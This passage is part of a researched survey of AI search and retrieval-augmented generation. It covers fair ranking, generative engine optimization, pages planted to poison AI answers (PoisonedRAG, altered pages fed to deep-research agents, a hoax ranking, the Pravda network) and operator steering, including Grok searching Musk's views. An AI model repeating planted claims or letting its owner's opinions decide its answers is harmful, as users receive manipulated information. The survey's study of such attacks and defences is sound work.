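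Random ranking might improve answers by changing the order of the documents or by changing which ones the model receives. The second explanation is more likely, because Cuconasu and colleagues found that shuffling the same five passages made no significant difference to accuracy. They also found that stronger retrievers brought in more misleading passages along with more correct ones. A random draw will sometimes replace a misleading passage near the top with a useful one from further down.

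### What happened to attribution

Kim and Diaz also used an entailment model to check which documents the answers drew on. Fairer retrieval generally spread attribution more evenly, but the answers drew on fewer of the retrieved documents because more of them were unhelpful. When many documents were only slightly useful, the generator sometimes relied mostly on the few good ones, which made attribution less even than retrieval.

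Some of the apparent gain in fairness may only mean that fewer documents got any credit, since attribution fell as retrieval became fairer. The measure adds up the squares of each document's attributed exposure and doesn't adjust for how many documents the answers used. If a generator drew on every document half as often, the score would fall to a quarter of its value, although the documents' shares would be as unequal as before.

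### Newer models and larger collections

The generators in this experiment date from 2022 and 2023 and are much weaker than current models. A stronger model might cope better with an irrelevant document in its prompt, so random ranking would reduce answer quality less. But it might also make better use of the best documents, in which case losing one would do more harm. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a current frontier model and published the results.

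The closest later studies mostly find that fairness reduces performance. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs*, tried random retrieval on clinical records. More varied retrieval reduced demographic bias but made the system less accurate, so they added a setting to control the balance. Medical questions may leave less room for shuffling, since an answer can depend on one particular record. Haque, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair RAG*, are more optimistic. They pair a group-balancing reranker with a correction to the generator, and report that the correction can serve other definitions of fairness with "minimal utility loss". But their system balances groups, so it doesn't test whether individual pages can be given equal exposure with little loss of utility.

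The collections also contained an unusually high share of useful documents. On the headline task, about 31% of a person's documents were useful to the model, and across all tasks and models the average ranged from about 10% to 51%. Five documents drawn completely at random will include at least one useful document 84% of the time if 31% of the collection is useful, but only 5% of the time if 1% is. Almost no page on the web is useful for any given question, so a system that drew at random from the whole web would fail nearly every time.

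The objection is weaker if the operator shuffles only the pages at the top of an ordinary search. Most of the pages Selvam and Ghosh reviewed from GPT-5.4's searches supported a fact the answer needed, so a random draw from such a list would usually include something useful. But these pages varied in quality, and a page can support one fact and still be wrong about others.

### Different answers to the same question

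With random ranking, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, which an average over 100 rankings doesn't show. An average loss of 2 points could mean that everyone gets a slightly worse answer, or that one person in fifty gets a useless one.

Ganguly (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, studies how much a single draw can change the quality of a ranking. In the simplest case, a list of M pages contains one relevant page at position j, and the draw moves it to any other position r with equal probability. Quality is 1 divided by the page's position, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The average change is

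average change = Σ |1/j − 1/r| / (M − 1)

with the sum taken over every position except j. In a list of ten, the average change is 0.79 if the page starts in first place and 0.18 if it starts in fifth. Random ranking is therefore riskiest when the original order was good. The risk is much smaller if the draw mostly swaps neighbouring pages, and it then no longer grows with the length of the list. Ganguly tested a more general version of the theory on rankings that research teams had submitted to a fair-ranking competition, and the predicted changes were close to the real ones.

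If a prompt holds five pages and the model reads them all equally well, moving the only relevant page from first to fifth doesn't make the answer worse, but moving it to sixth leaves it out of the prompt. An operator could reduce this risk by always including a page that is clearly the best and shuffling the rest.

How much the variation matters depends on the subject. Two shoppers can reasonably get different lists of good running shoes, but two patients who ask about the same drug interaction should get the same warning. An operator could keep answers consistent for each person by reusing the same random draw whenever that person repeats a question, but answers would still differ between people.

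### Paying for irrelevant sources

Kim and Diaz warn that if operators pay for sources, random ranking could send money to providers of irrelevant pages. In the shoe example, if the operator paid a fixed amount for each page in the prompt, the two pages about socks would receive 19% of the money with α at 1 and 4% with α at 2.

Paying for measured contribution would avoid this, because a page about socks doesn't improve an answer about running shoes. But under a fixed order, C and D would still earn nothing. *Causal Memory Policy* treats this as a reason to randomise. If a system records how likely it was to retrieve each document, it can estimate the value of low-ranked documents from their occasional appearances. A page with an exposure of 0.05 would appear in about 50 prompts out of 1,000, which may be enough to show whether it helps. The operator would have to accept some worse answers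 in the meantime and decide whether to pay providers for pages included only as a test.

### Why randomising cannot repair biased scores

Random ranking shares exposure among pages that have similar scores. If the scores themselves are biased, it mostly preserves the bias.

Suppose instead that pages E and F are reviews as useful as the makers' pages, but the retriever has marked them down because they use regional spellings. With six equally useful pages and two places, each page should have an exposure of 0.33. With α at 2, E and F get only 0.05 and 0.03. Repeating the draw a million times doesn't help, because the average settles on those figures. The operator could lower α to 0, but then every useless page in the collection would have the same chance as the useful ones. The system can't use the scores to distinguish bad pages from those it has underrated.

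*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) compared four rankers using the first 100 words of 4,800 Wikipedia articles about people in 48 fields, half of them about women. An embedder found 50 candidates for questions such as who would be a good role model in a given field. One of the rankers then chose five, and GPT-4o-mini named people from those five and cited their articles. Each ranker had 80 trials.

The standard ranker followed the embedder's scores. The plain stochastic ranker used Plackett–Luce sampling, as Kim and Diaz did. The forced ranker was designed to give about half the places to women, choosing the best-scoring candidate where it could. The representative ranker also drew at random, but it tracked women's share of exposure as it filled the list and adjusted their chances of being drawn to bring that share toward 50%. If too few places remained to reach the target any other way, it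 drew only from women.

| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Correctly grounded citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Plain stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Women made up half of the collection but received an eighth of the exposure from the standard ranker. Plain random ranking did not help. Their share fell slightly, to 9.4%, though that drop could be chance. The representative ranker corrected the imbalance, but the share of named people whom the model correctly cited from the supplied articles fell by 25.5 percentage points. Tikoo attributes this fall to the less relevant articles that the ranker had to promote to meet its target.

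The forced ranker's results suggest that group balance need not reduce grounding so much. Its 29.2% understates how many women reached the model, because the exposure measure gives more weight to higher places. If women took the last two of the five places, the usual discount for position would put their share at 28%, although they would hold 40% of the places. For a model that reads all five articles about equally, 40% is the better figure. If the model does read them that way, the forced ranker achieved much of the balance with no loss of grounding, and the representative ranker may have lost a lot of grounding for positions that mattered little.

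This is a small study with one embedder and one fairly weak model. Grounding also doesn't measure whether the people named were good answers. Still, the results show that a system can pursue equal treatment of pages with similar scores without making progress on equal treatment of groups.

To set a group target, an operator must also know which group each page belongs to and what share the group should have. Patro and colleagues note that companies often have to guess people's demographic details, and that wrong guesses can harm the groups the companies meant to help. Half was a natural target in Tikoo's balanced collection, but few real collections have such an obvious one. The target must also be for exposure, because FARO, the method from Zhao and colleagues, and the embedders that lean the opposite way from the model use groups to balance what the answers say, which can leave exposure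 very uneven.

### Should RAG systems use it?

Even if equally useful sources deserve equal exposure, an operator may have better ways to provide it than random ranking. It can include more pages, rotate them, or rearrange the list after scoring. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) show in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that rearranging the list after scoring is sometimes the only way to get the best balance of quality and group fairness.

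Scoring has this limit because it treats each page separately, while fairness between groups depends on the whole list. Suppose one page from a small publisher and two from large ones are equally relevant and compete for human attention. The three positions get attention of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. A system that scores pages only by relevance and group must put the small publisher's page first or last, because the large publishers' pages have the same score. The gap in average attention between the groups is then 0.43 or 0.32. Putting the small publisher's page in the middle reduces the gap to 0.12, but no fixed score can produce that order. If the system shuffles all three pages, the gap averages 0.29 per list.

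Singh and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even with random scores if unfairness is measured in each ranking separately and then averaged. If a system instead averages attention over many requests before comparing the groups, as Diaz and colleagues do for individual pages, shuffling the three pages brings the gap to zero. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether a publisher can wait for its turn. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, rearranging the list after scoring came much closer to the best possible trade-offs, provided the system kept several partial lists as candidates instead of committing to the best-looking page at each step.

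The evidence supports only a narrower version of the original argument for random ranking. Random ranking makes most sense when the shortlisted pages have nearly equal scores, many sources can answer the question well, and the operator has tested the settings on its own model. The four shoe makers fit that description, but a question about the maximum dose of a medicine usually doesn't. If only the official label has the right figure, there are no equally good pages to share exposure with, and every draw that leaves the label out risks giving someone a wrong answer.

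## How publishers and outsiders influence what is retrieved

The maker of shoe D can't change how an engine ranks pages, but it can change its own page. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web content so that answer engines retrieve and cite it more. Many firms now sell GEO. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 providers and found advertised entry prices of $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market. Governments, pranksters and fraudsters can use the same methods.

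### Where optimization ends and manipulation begins

Honest and dishonest publishers both change text that a model will read, so the technique alone doesn't separate GEO from manipulation. Martinez proposes four tests, and legitimate optimization has to pass all of them. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Readers must be able to verify the statistics, reviews and references. The text must inform people and contain no hidden commands to the model. The publisher must also disclose any commercial interest and describe competitors fairly. Here is how five cases do:

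| Case | Facts and qualifications true | Evidence verifiable | No hidden commands | Interest disclosed, rivals treated fairly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shoe maker adds a correct statistic | Yes | Yes, if it gives the source | Yes | Yes |
| A health ministry rewrites its advice so that engines find it | Only if the exceptions survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A firm publishes a list that ranks itself first | Depends on the claims | Often not | Yes | Only if it admits its interest and judges rivals fairly |
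| A site hides text for machines to read | Depends on the text | Not by ordinary visitors | Not if the text gives orders | No |
| A state network publishes thousands of articles | Not when it spreads false stories | Often not | Usually | No |

The ministry has good intentions but could still fail the first test. Suppose it advises that adults can take a medicine twice a day unless they have kidney disease, and a writer splits this advice into short questions and answers, with the exception in a separate passage. A retriever may then return the dosage without the exception, which makes the new page more dangerous than the old one.

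The self-ranked list shows that disclosure on a page may not reach the user. Someone who sees a shoe maker rank its own shoe first on its website can allow for the maker's interest, but an AI answer that repeats the ranking may leave out who wrote it.

Lists in which a company ranks itself may do little for that company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of AI answers that used a self-ranked list left out the brand that published it. The list may instead have helped the engine find the brand's competitors.

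Google bans text hidden on a page solely to manipulate search engines, such as white letters on a white background, but allows hidden text meant for screen readers. Its spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results, and sites that violate these policies may rank lower or disappear from results. Google added the wording about AI answers on May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), which describes the change as a clarification of existing rules.

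Martinez's tests apply to one document at a time, so they don't account for volume. If a state published ten thousand accurate, clearly labelled articles, each could pass, but together they might crowd out every other source on a subject. Google has a separate rule against "scaled content abuse", producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings.

### The original experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). As Martinez describes the experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 questions and had it write five answers to each. They then rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and compared the results with the original.

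Their main measure was the share of the answer's words that the model attributed to each page, with words near the start counting for more. The five shares add up to 100%. These are some of the average results for the rewritten page:

| Change to the page | Share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | – |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
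| Improve the writing | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Repeat keywords | 17.7% | −8% |

The popular claim that GEO raises visibility by 40% comes from the first result, which describes a page's share of the text in an answer, and only when the page was already in the prompt. The experiment didn't test whether a search engine would find the rewritten page or whether anyone would click on its link. It also didn't require the added quotations and statistics to be true.

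The effect also depended on the page's initial rank. Adding citations to a page more than doubled its share of the answer if it ranked fifth, but reduced that share by 30% if it ranked first. A smaller test on Perplexity, with 200 examples, found gains of up to 22% on the same measure, but the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

### Smaller gains in later tests

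The same methods did worse than no change at all in a recent test. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, added an advertiser's page to the top five Google results and tried all nine of the original methods with three newer models:

| Model writing the answer | Unchanged page | Nine original methods | Rewriting rules adapted to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 10.9% to 12.2% | 12.1% |
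| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 4.6% to 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-plus | 5.2% | 2.8% to 3.7% | 4.3% |

The last column shows AutoGEO, a system that learns an engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match. Its developers had reported an average gain of 36%. Differences in the starting pages may explain some of the conflict. Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote pages from real search results, while Liu and Xu started with an advertiser's page written by a model. A page that is already fluent and well organised probably gains less from a rewrite that improves fluency.

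Liu and Xu increased visibility with their own method. It searches for a good combination of 13 features, such as length, number of statistics and ease of reading, and has a model write a new page to match. The method tests dozens of combinations on the engine, five times each, which a publisher can do more easily in a laboratory than on a live product.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest challenge to the early results. According to Martinez, it tested 54 pairings of method and subject area, using about 1,900 queries, and found a significant gain in only three, none of which involved answering questions. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such gains. Moving a page higher in the prompt helped more than most rewrites. *E-GEO* (2025) tested 15 common methods on shopping questions and found that ten had no effect or did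 harm. Prompts that its researchers had refined through repeated testing did better.

These studies all find that the text of a page can affect how a model uses it. Their results differ on whether the same writing techniques work across subjects and engines, and most of the later evidence suggests they don't.

### Being found and being cited

Rewriting a page can make it easier to cite but harder to find. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested this with a complete pipeline that searched 171,003 documents, reranked the results and wrote an answer. Rewriting only a page's main text lowered its presence in the retriever's top 20 by about 9%, its presence in the reranker's top 10 by 16%, and its citations by 6%.

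The smaller fall in citations suggests that the rewrites helped pages that reached the top ten. If the generator could cite only those pages, each became about 12% more likely to be cited (0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 1.12). The rewrites would therefore have looked successful in an experiment that started with the pages already in the prompt, even though the average page lost citations in the full system.

It may be better to find out why an engine ignores a particular page. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, compared 949 pairs of pages in which an engine had retrieved both for the same question but cited only one. They used a model to find the likely reason for each failure:

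| Reason the page got no citation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| It didn't contain what the question called for | 65.5% |
| Software couldn't read the page properly | 23.6% |
| The information was there but badly presented | 5.4% |
| Causes outside the page, such as a better-known rival | 5.5% |

Human judges agreed with the model's category in 84% of the cases they checked. Most of the missed citations seem justified, because the page didn't have the answer. For example, a page about British tax deadlines doesn't help an American who asks when taxes are due, however well someone rewrites it.

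Tian and colleagues then built a system that diagnoses each page and makes a targeted repair. It changed about 5% of the text and raised citation rates by 15% to 40% in relative terms, on questions it had not seen while making the repairs. The general rewriting methods changed 25% of the text and sometimes hurt pages on niche subjects. Some pages never gained a citation because a dominant competitor always won. The system's gains also apply to pages the engine had already retrieved.

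There is even less evidence about visitors. On one website that Martinez discusses, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after GEO changes to some pages, but visits to the unchanged pages had already grown 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After a statistical correction, the estimated effect of the changes was 1.8-fold, but a check for false positives couldn't rule out chance. None of the 45 studies in the survey showed a lasting effect on retrieval or clicks across several engines.

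### When every competitor does it

Early users of a method can gain at their rivals' expense, and the gain shrinks as the rivals copy them. Suppose five equally good pages each start with 20% of an answer, and a rewrite raises the first page's share to 28%, close to what Aggarwal and colleagues measured for quotations. If each rewrite multiplies a page's pull on the model by the same amount, the shares change like this:

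| Pages rewritten | Share of each rewritten page | Share of each unchanged page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 23% | 15% |
| 4 | 22% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | – |

Each publisher gets a larger share by rewriting its page, whatever the others do. But once all five have done so, each is back at 20% and has paid for the rewriting. In experiments by Puerto and colleagues, gains likewise shrank toward zero as more of the competing pages used a method.

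Users may still benefit even when no publisher gains on the others. For example, if five shoe makers all add test results that anyone can check, the answer improves. But if they all add invented quotations, the answer gets worse and an honest sixth maker falls behind.

### Planted pages

Outsiders can influence answers by adding false material. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the *PoisonedRAG* experiment showed a few planted documents could make a system give a chosen answer to a specific question. The experiment assumed that the attacker could add documents to the collection, which is difficult with a company's private files, but anyone can publish on the open web.

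In 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain got a false claim into AI answers by publishing an article on his personal website. The article ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, put him first, and cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his ranking as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also made up a list of traffic police officers known for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for it during their interview, Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers.

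A hot dog ranking is harmless, but Germain says he found companies using the same approach for medical products and financial advice. His success was hard to copy. When Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published an article that gave her the title at a later contest, the AI tool still named Germain. He thinks this was because his BBC report and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false.

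Outsiders can plant text on an existing page instead of creating a new one. Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. On many subjects, these agents kept returning to the same few pages that the public can edit or comment on. To avoid planting anything on the live web, the researchers added a short recommendation to the copy of one such page in the search results that three open agents received.

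The altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs on a subject. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the product or place it promoted. Multiplying these rates gives about 22% to 39% of all reports. One agent recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin. In a test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, 10% of the reports recommended a made-up compound. The researchers couldn't run the full test on OpenAI's or Google's agents, but 12% of the links in Gemini's reports led to pages of this kind.

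People already sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO provider $14 to promote a scientific technique they had invented. Within 28 minutes, the provider had published 13 posts on five websites. An hour later, the Chinese engine Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

### The Pravda network

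The best-known dispute over planted content concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 through sites that look independent of one another, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so people may not be the intended audience.

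In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in a third of their answers. Commentators called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with claims in the hope that models will learn them in training or find them in a search.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to UTS (2025), so at least 3% must have mentioned such a site without repeating disinformation, perhaps to reject its claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the references reflect gaps in reliable coverage, or "data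 voids", rather than successful grooming.

The difference between 33% and 5% comes at least partly from how the tests were designed. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, so its figure measures how chatbots handle those stories, not how often ordinary users would encounter them. Alyukov and colleagues used different prompts and fewer chatbots, and they call their study a preliminary audit with a narrow focus. Neither figure is a good estimate of exposure among the public as a whole.

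The two explanations are compatible. A gap in coverage can leave a chatbot with nothing better to retrieve, and a network that publishes thousands of articles a day can fill that gap with propaganda. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states deliberately look for such gaps. Language may matter too, since Carragher and Carley found more citations to state-controlled media when users asked in a country's own language.

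If gaps in coverage are the main problem, reliable publishers can help by covering false stories early, in the languages and words that people use to search for them. If the main problem is how much the Pravda network publishes, engines have to recognise its sites and exclude them. A chatbot's link to a Pravda site is evidence only that its search found the page, and doesn't show whether the model had learned the claim in training.

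### Why rare questions are the weak point

A retriever returns the best pages it can find, even when they are poor. If a thousand good pages answer a question and the prompt has room for five, a planted page must outrank nearly all of them to be included. But a planted page on a subject nobody else has written about ranks first by default. The other documents in the prompt won't contradict it, and the model probably learned nothing in training that would.

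Liu and colleagues tested this on ten live engines in China and the West. They published 27 articles on nine public websites, covering an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a subject that many people had already discussed. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, so the researchers could recognise them in an answer. The percentages in this table count only engines that cited an article at all, starting from the first day they did so:

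| Subject of the articles | Engines that cited them within a week | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Across all the engines and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

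The invented product was as new to the web as the invented concept, but it had less effect. A question about which product to buy already has many real answers. The effect seems to depend on how many pages compete to answer the question. Liu and colleagues caution that the three subjects also differed in other ways, so competition may not explain the whole gap.

Where someone publishes also matters. In a comparison on little-discussed subjects, one article on a website that the engines often cited had an effect sooner than a matching article elsewhere. On one rarely cited site, it took 20 articles to get a response, and 40 articles on a newly tested WordPress blog produced no citation within a week. Germain needed only one article on his own website, perhaps because search engines already had a record of the site or nobody had written about his subject before.

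Lawfare describes how propagandists repeat specific terms from a false story across fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up. Someone who hears the story and searches for those terms will mostly find the pages where they originated, because reliable publishers have had no reason to use them. An engine that breaks a common question into several narrow searches may run into the same problem without the user knowing.

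Popular subjects are also vulnerable. Many people have written about Mexican food in Austin, but the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study relied on a few public pages about it. Text added to one of those pages benefits from the page's existing ranking.

### What defences can and cannot do

An engine can exclude or down-rank untrusted websites. This works well against a known network such as Pravda, but badly against sites that mix reliable and planted pages. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, eight of the ten websites each engine cited most let ordinary users publish. When Zhang and colleagues removed all user-published material from the agents' search results, the attack stopped, but the reports got worse.

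Strict vetting also hurts honest newcomers. A small new shoe maker has no reputation, and its page about its own shoe is bound to be promotional. Martinez warns that a filter strong enough to remove self-promotion may penalise small publishers, while a weak one favours whoever can publish the most.

Checking whether several sources agree is useful only if they are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. If they work separately, the chance that all three make it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two copy the first, the chance is still one in ten. Software that only counts websites could treat the Pravda sites, or the 13 posts from the $14 purchase, as broad agreement. Software also has to detect when a page rejects a claim it mentions, or it will count a debunking as support, as Germain suspects happened with his BBC report.

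One promising defence is to rerank the retrieved documents by how they relate to each other before they reach the model. Martinez reports that one such method, GRADA, cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. But comparing documents can't help when only one page covers the subject. An engine that required two independent sources for every claim would block both Germain's hot dog contest and a local newspaper's exclusive report. It could instead use the single source and tell the user that no other source confirms it.

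Provenance checks look at who published a page, when, and whether it copies something older. They could trace a Pravda article back to the state broadcaster that first ran it. They could also flag near-identical posts that appeared within minutes of each other, or an account that suddenly changed subject, as happened with the accounts used for the $14 purchase. Liu and colleagues suggest these signals but haven't tested how many planted pages they would catch or how many honest ones they would flag, such as pages from ordinary marketing campaigns, which also publish in bursts.

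Even a perfect record of a page's origin can't show that the page is true. Germain's article really was a post by a named journalist on his own website, but everything it said about the contest was false. The record also doesn't show whether someone paid for a post, unless the publisher discloses it.

Deleting a planted page may not end its influence at once. After 11 days, Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles and kept asking the same questions. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept four days later, when the test ended. Operators who want to correct an engine's answers quickly therefore also have to clear its stored copies.

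## How companies that run AI search can steer answers

Outsiders can change only the pages that an engine might find. The operator controls what happens next, from the search queries to the links. Steering is an operator's deliberate use of these choices to change what answers say or cite. An operator that owned shoe maker D, for example, could help its own shoe in five ways:

| Form of steering | What the operator does | Record that would reveal it |
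|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Adds 0.04 to the score of D's page, which moves it from fourth place to first | The ranked list with its scores |
| Excluding | Blocks a review site that criticised D's shoe | The list of blocked sites |
| Instructing | Tells the model to trust D's test results and doubt other makers' | The operator's instructions to the model |
| Inserting | Puts an advertisement for D into the text the model reads | The full prompt or the advertising contract |
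| Choosing searches | Adds D's name to queries about running shoes | The log of search queries |

Users rarely see these records. In all five cases they could read a fluent recommendation of shoe D with working links.

### Steering, curation and personalisation

Every operator selects sources, and most of this is ordinary curation, such as keeping out spam or preferring the official label for a question about a medicine. Unlike steering, curation aims to improve the answer, whatever it turns out to say. A rough test is whether the operator would have made the same choice if the source had taken the other side. An operator that drops a review site for inventing its reviews would do so even if the site had praised shoe D, but an operator that drops it for criticising shoe D would have kept it in that case.

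Personalisation fits a search to the person asking, such as when ChatGPT adds "vegan" to a search for restaurants. It becomes steering if the operator uses what it knows about the person for its own benefit, for example by sending wealthy users to the shop that pays the highest commission.

Steering isn't always wrong. Kim and colleagues used a small embedder to offset the bias of a much larger model, deliberately changing what the answers said, and many users would probably approve. But outsiders can seldom observe an operator's purpose, so they may be able to show that an engine favours a site but not why.

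### Two operators with the same model

Two hypothetical operators run the same AI model and take questions about whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. The model has no lean of its own on this subject, and its sensitivity to the documents is 0.8. Each operator searches only its own list of approved publishers. Documents from the first list have an average lean of 0.75 in favour of the charge, and documents from the second have an average lean of −0.75. In the linear model, leaving out the error term, the output bias is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for the first operator and −0.6 for the second. If every answer takes a side, the first operator's answers support the charge 80% of the time and the second's 20%.

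Someone who asks the first engine will probably read that the charge is a good idea, and the links may support every sentence. It is hard to call this the model's view, since the same model usually gives the opposite answer on the other engine. The engines differ only in their lists of publishers, which the operators chose. The user reads arguments from one list, presented as a summary of the evidence, and never sees the arguments from the other.

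The operator may not share those views. It may have picked the publishers with the cheapest licences, or the newspapers that oppose the charge may have blocked its crawler. Neither would count as steering, because nobody meant to change the answers, but the user would read the same answers as if someone had. A ban on deliberate steering would therefore miss these cases. Comparing the two engines' answers could detect the difference whatever its cause.

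### Grok and its owner's opinions

The clearest public example of an operator telling a model which sources to trust involves Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The line was an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking for approval, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. The existence of the instruction is well established, but the explanation of how it got there comes only from xAI.

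That July, xAI changed the instructions again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI now told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Users' complaints don't show how much this changed its answers. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, telling models not to favour any source made little difference, so an operator's instructions may have less effect than the operator intends.

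A few days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced this on his first attempt and describes it in *Grok* (2025). He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed reasoning included a statement that Grok had no personal opinions. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject. After retrieving 10 web pages and 19 posts, it answered "Israel".

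In another user's run, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The two runs show how much the choice of search can vary for one question, but they can't prove that the searches determined the answers. The wording also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on both sides.

Grok's published instructions don't support the suspicion that xAI wanted it to search for Musk's views. They never mentioned Musk, and they told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. The suspicion was natural because, as The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) says, Musk had tried to make Grok challenge what he regards as "woke" orthodoxy. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because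 it had information that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15 and added an instruction that Grok's answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) adds that xAI also promised a fix to the model itself. That promise matters because a model can pick up a habit in training that appears nowhere in its instructions. The instructions therefore can't rule out steering through training, but there is no direct evidence of it either. What the searches do establish is that Grok's answers on contested questions could depend on its owner's posts.

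### Paid content and the operator's own services

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It said it would label the ads and keep them separate from the answers, and that they would not influence what ChatGPT says. Users can check an ad's label and position, but they can't check whether the answer also favors the advertiser.

The operator could test this by showing advertisements to a random half of users and comparing the answers. Suppose ChatGPT names the advertised shoe in 300 of 1,000 answers without advertisements and 330 of 1,000 with them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. With 10,000 answers in each group and the same percentages, chance would almost never produce it. Outsiders could collect that many answers but couldn't randomly assign who sees the advertisements, so they would find it much harder to separate the effect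 of the advertising from other differences between users.

In July 2026, the European Commission found that Google favours its own services in ordinary search and fined it €460 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) gives shopping, hotels, transport and sports as examples (the rest of the €890 million concerns Google's app store). The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), adds translation and games.

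Google (2026) had written in March that it does not favor its own products and designs its rankings to show the most relevant and highest-quality results. The Commission looked at both the order of results and their prominence on the page. Prominence includes how often Google shows a service, how much information it displays and whether users can interact with it, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026).

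According to the same article, Google assembles a block of product advertisements but shows it only if it outperforms the text advertisements that could appear instead. Advertising income can therefore influence what else fits on the page, even if Google labels every advertisement correctly.

The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, and the Commission hasn't found that Google favours its own services in either. It may be reasonable to suspect that it does, because the Commission found Google doing so in another part of the page.

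### Licensing deals

Some operators pay publishers to use their articles, but there is little public evidence on whether these partners also get more links. The Tow Center's test with article excerpts showed that a deal doesn't guarantee credit, but it didn't compare partners with similar publishers that had no deal.

Comparing how often an operator links to publishers with and without deals could mislead, because operators have good reason to seek deals with publishers they already cite often. It would be better to compare how each group's share of citations changes from before a deal to after it. If a partner's share rose from 4% to 6% while the share of similar publishers without deals rose from 4% to 5%, the best estimate of the deal's effect would be one percentage point.

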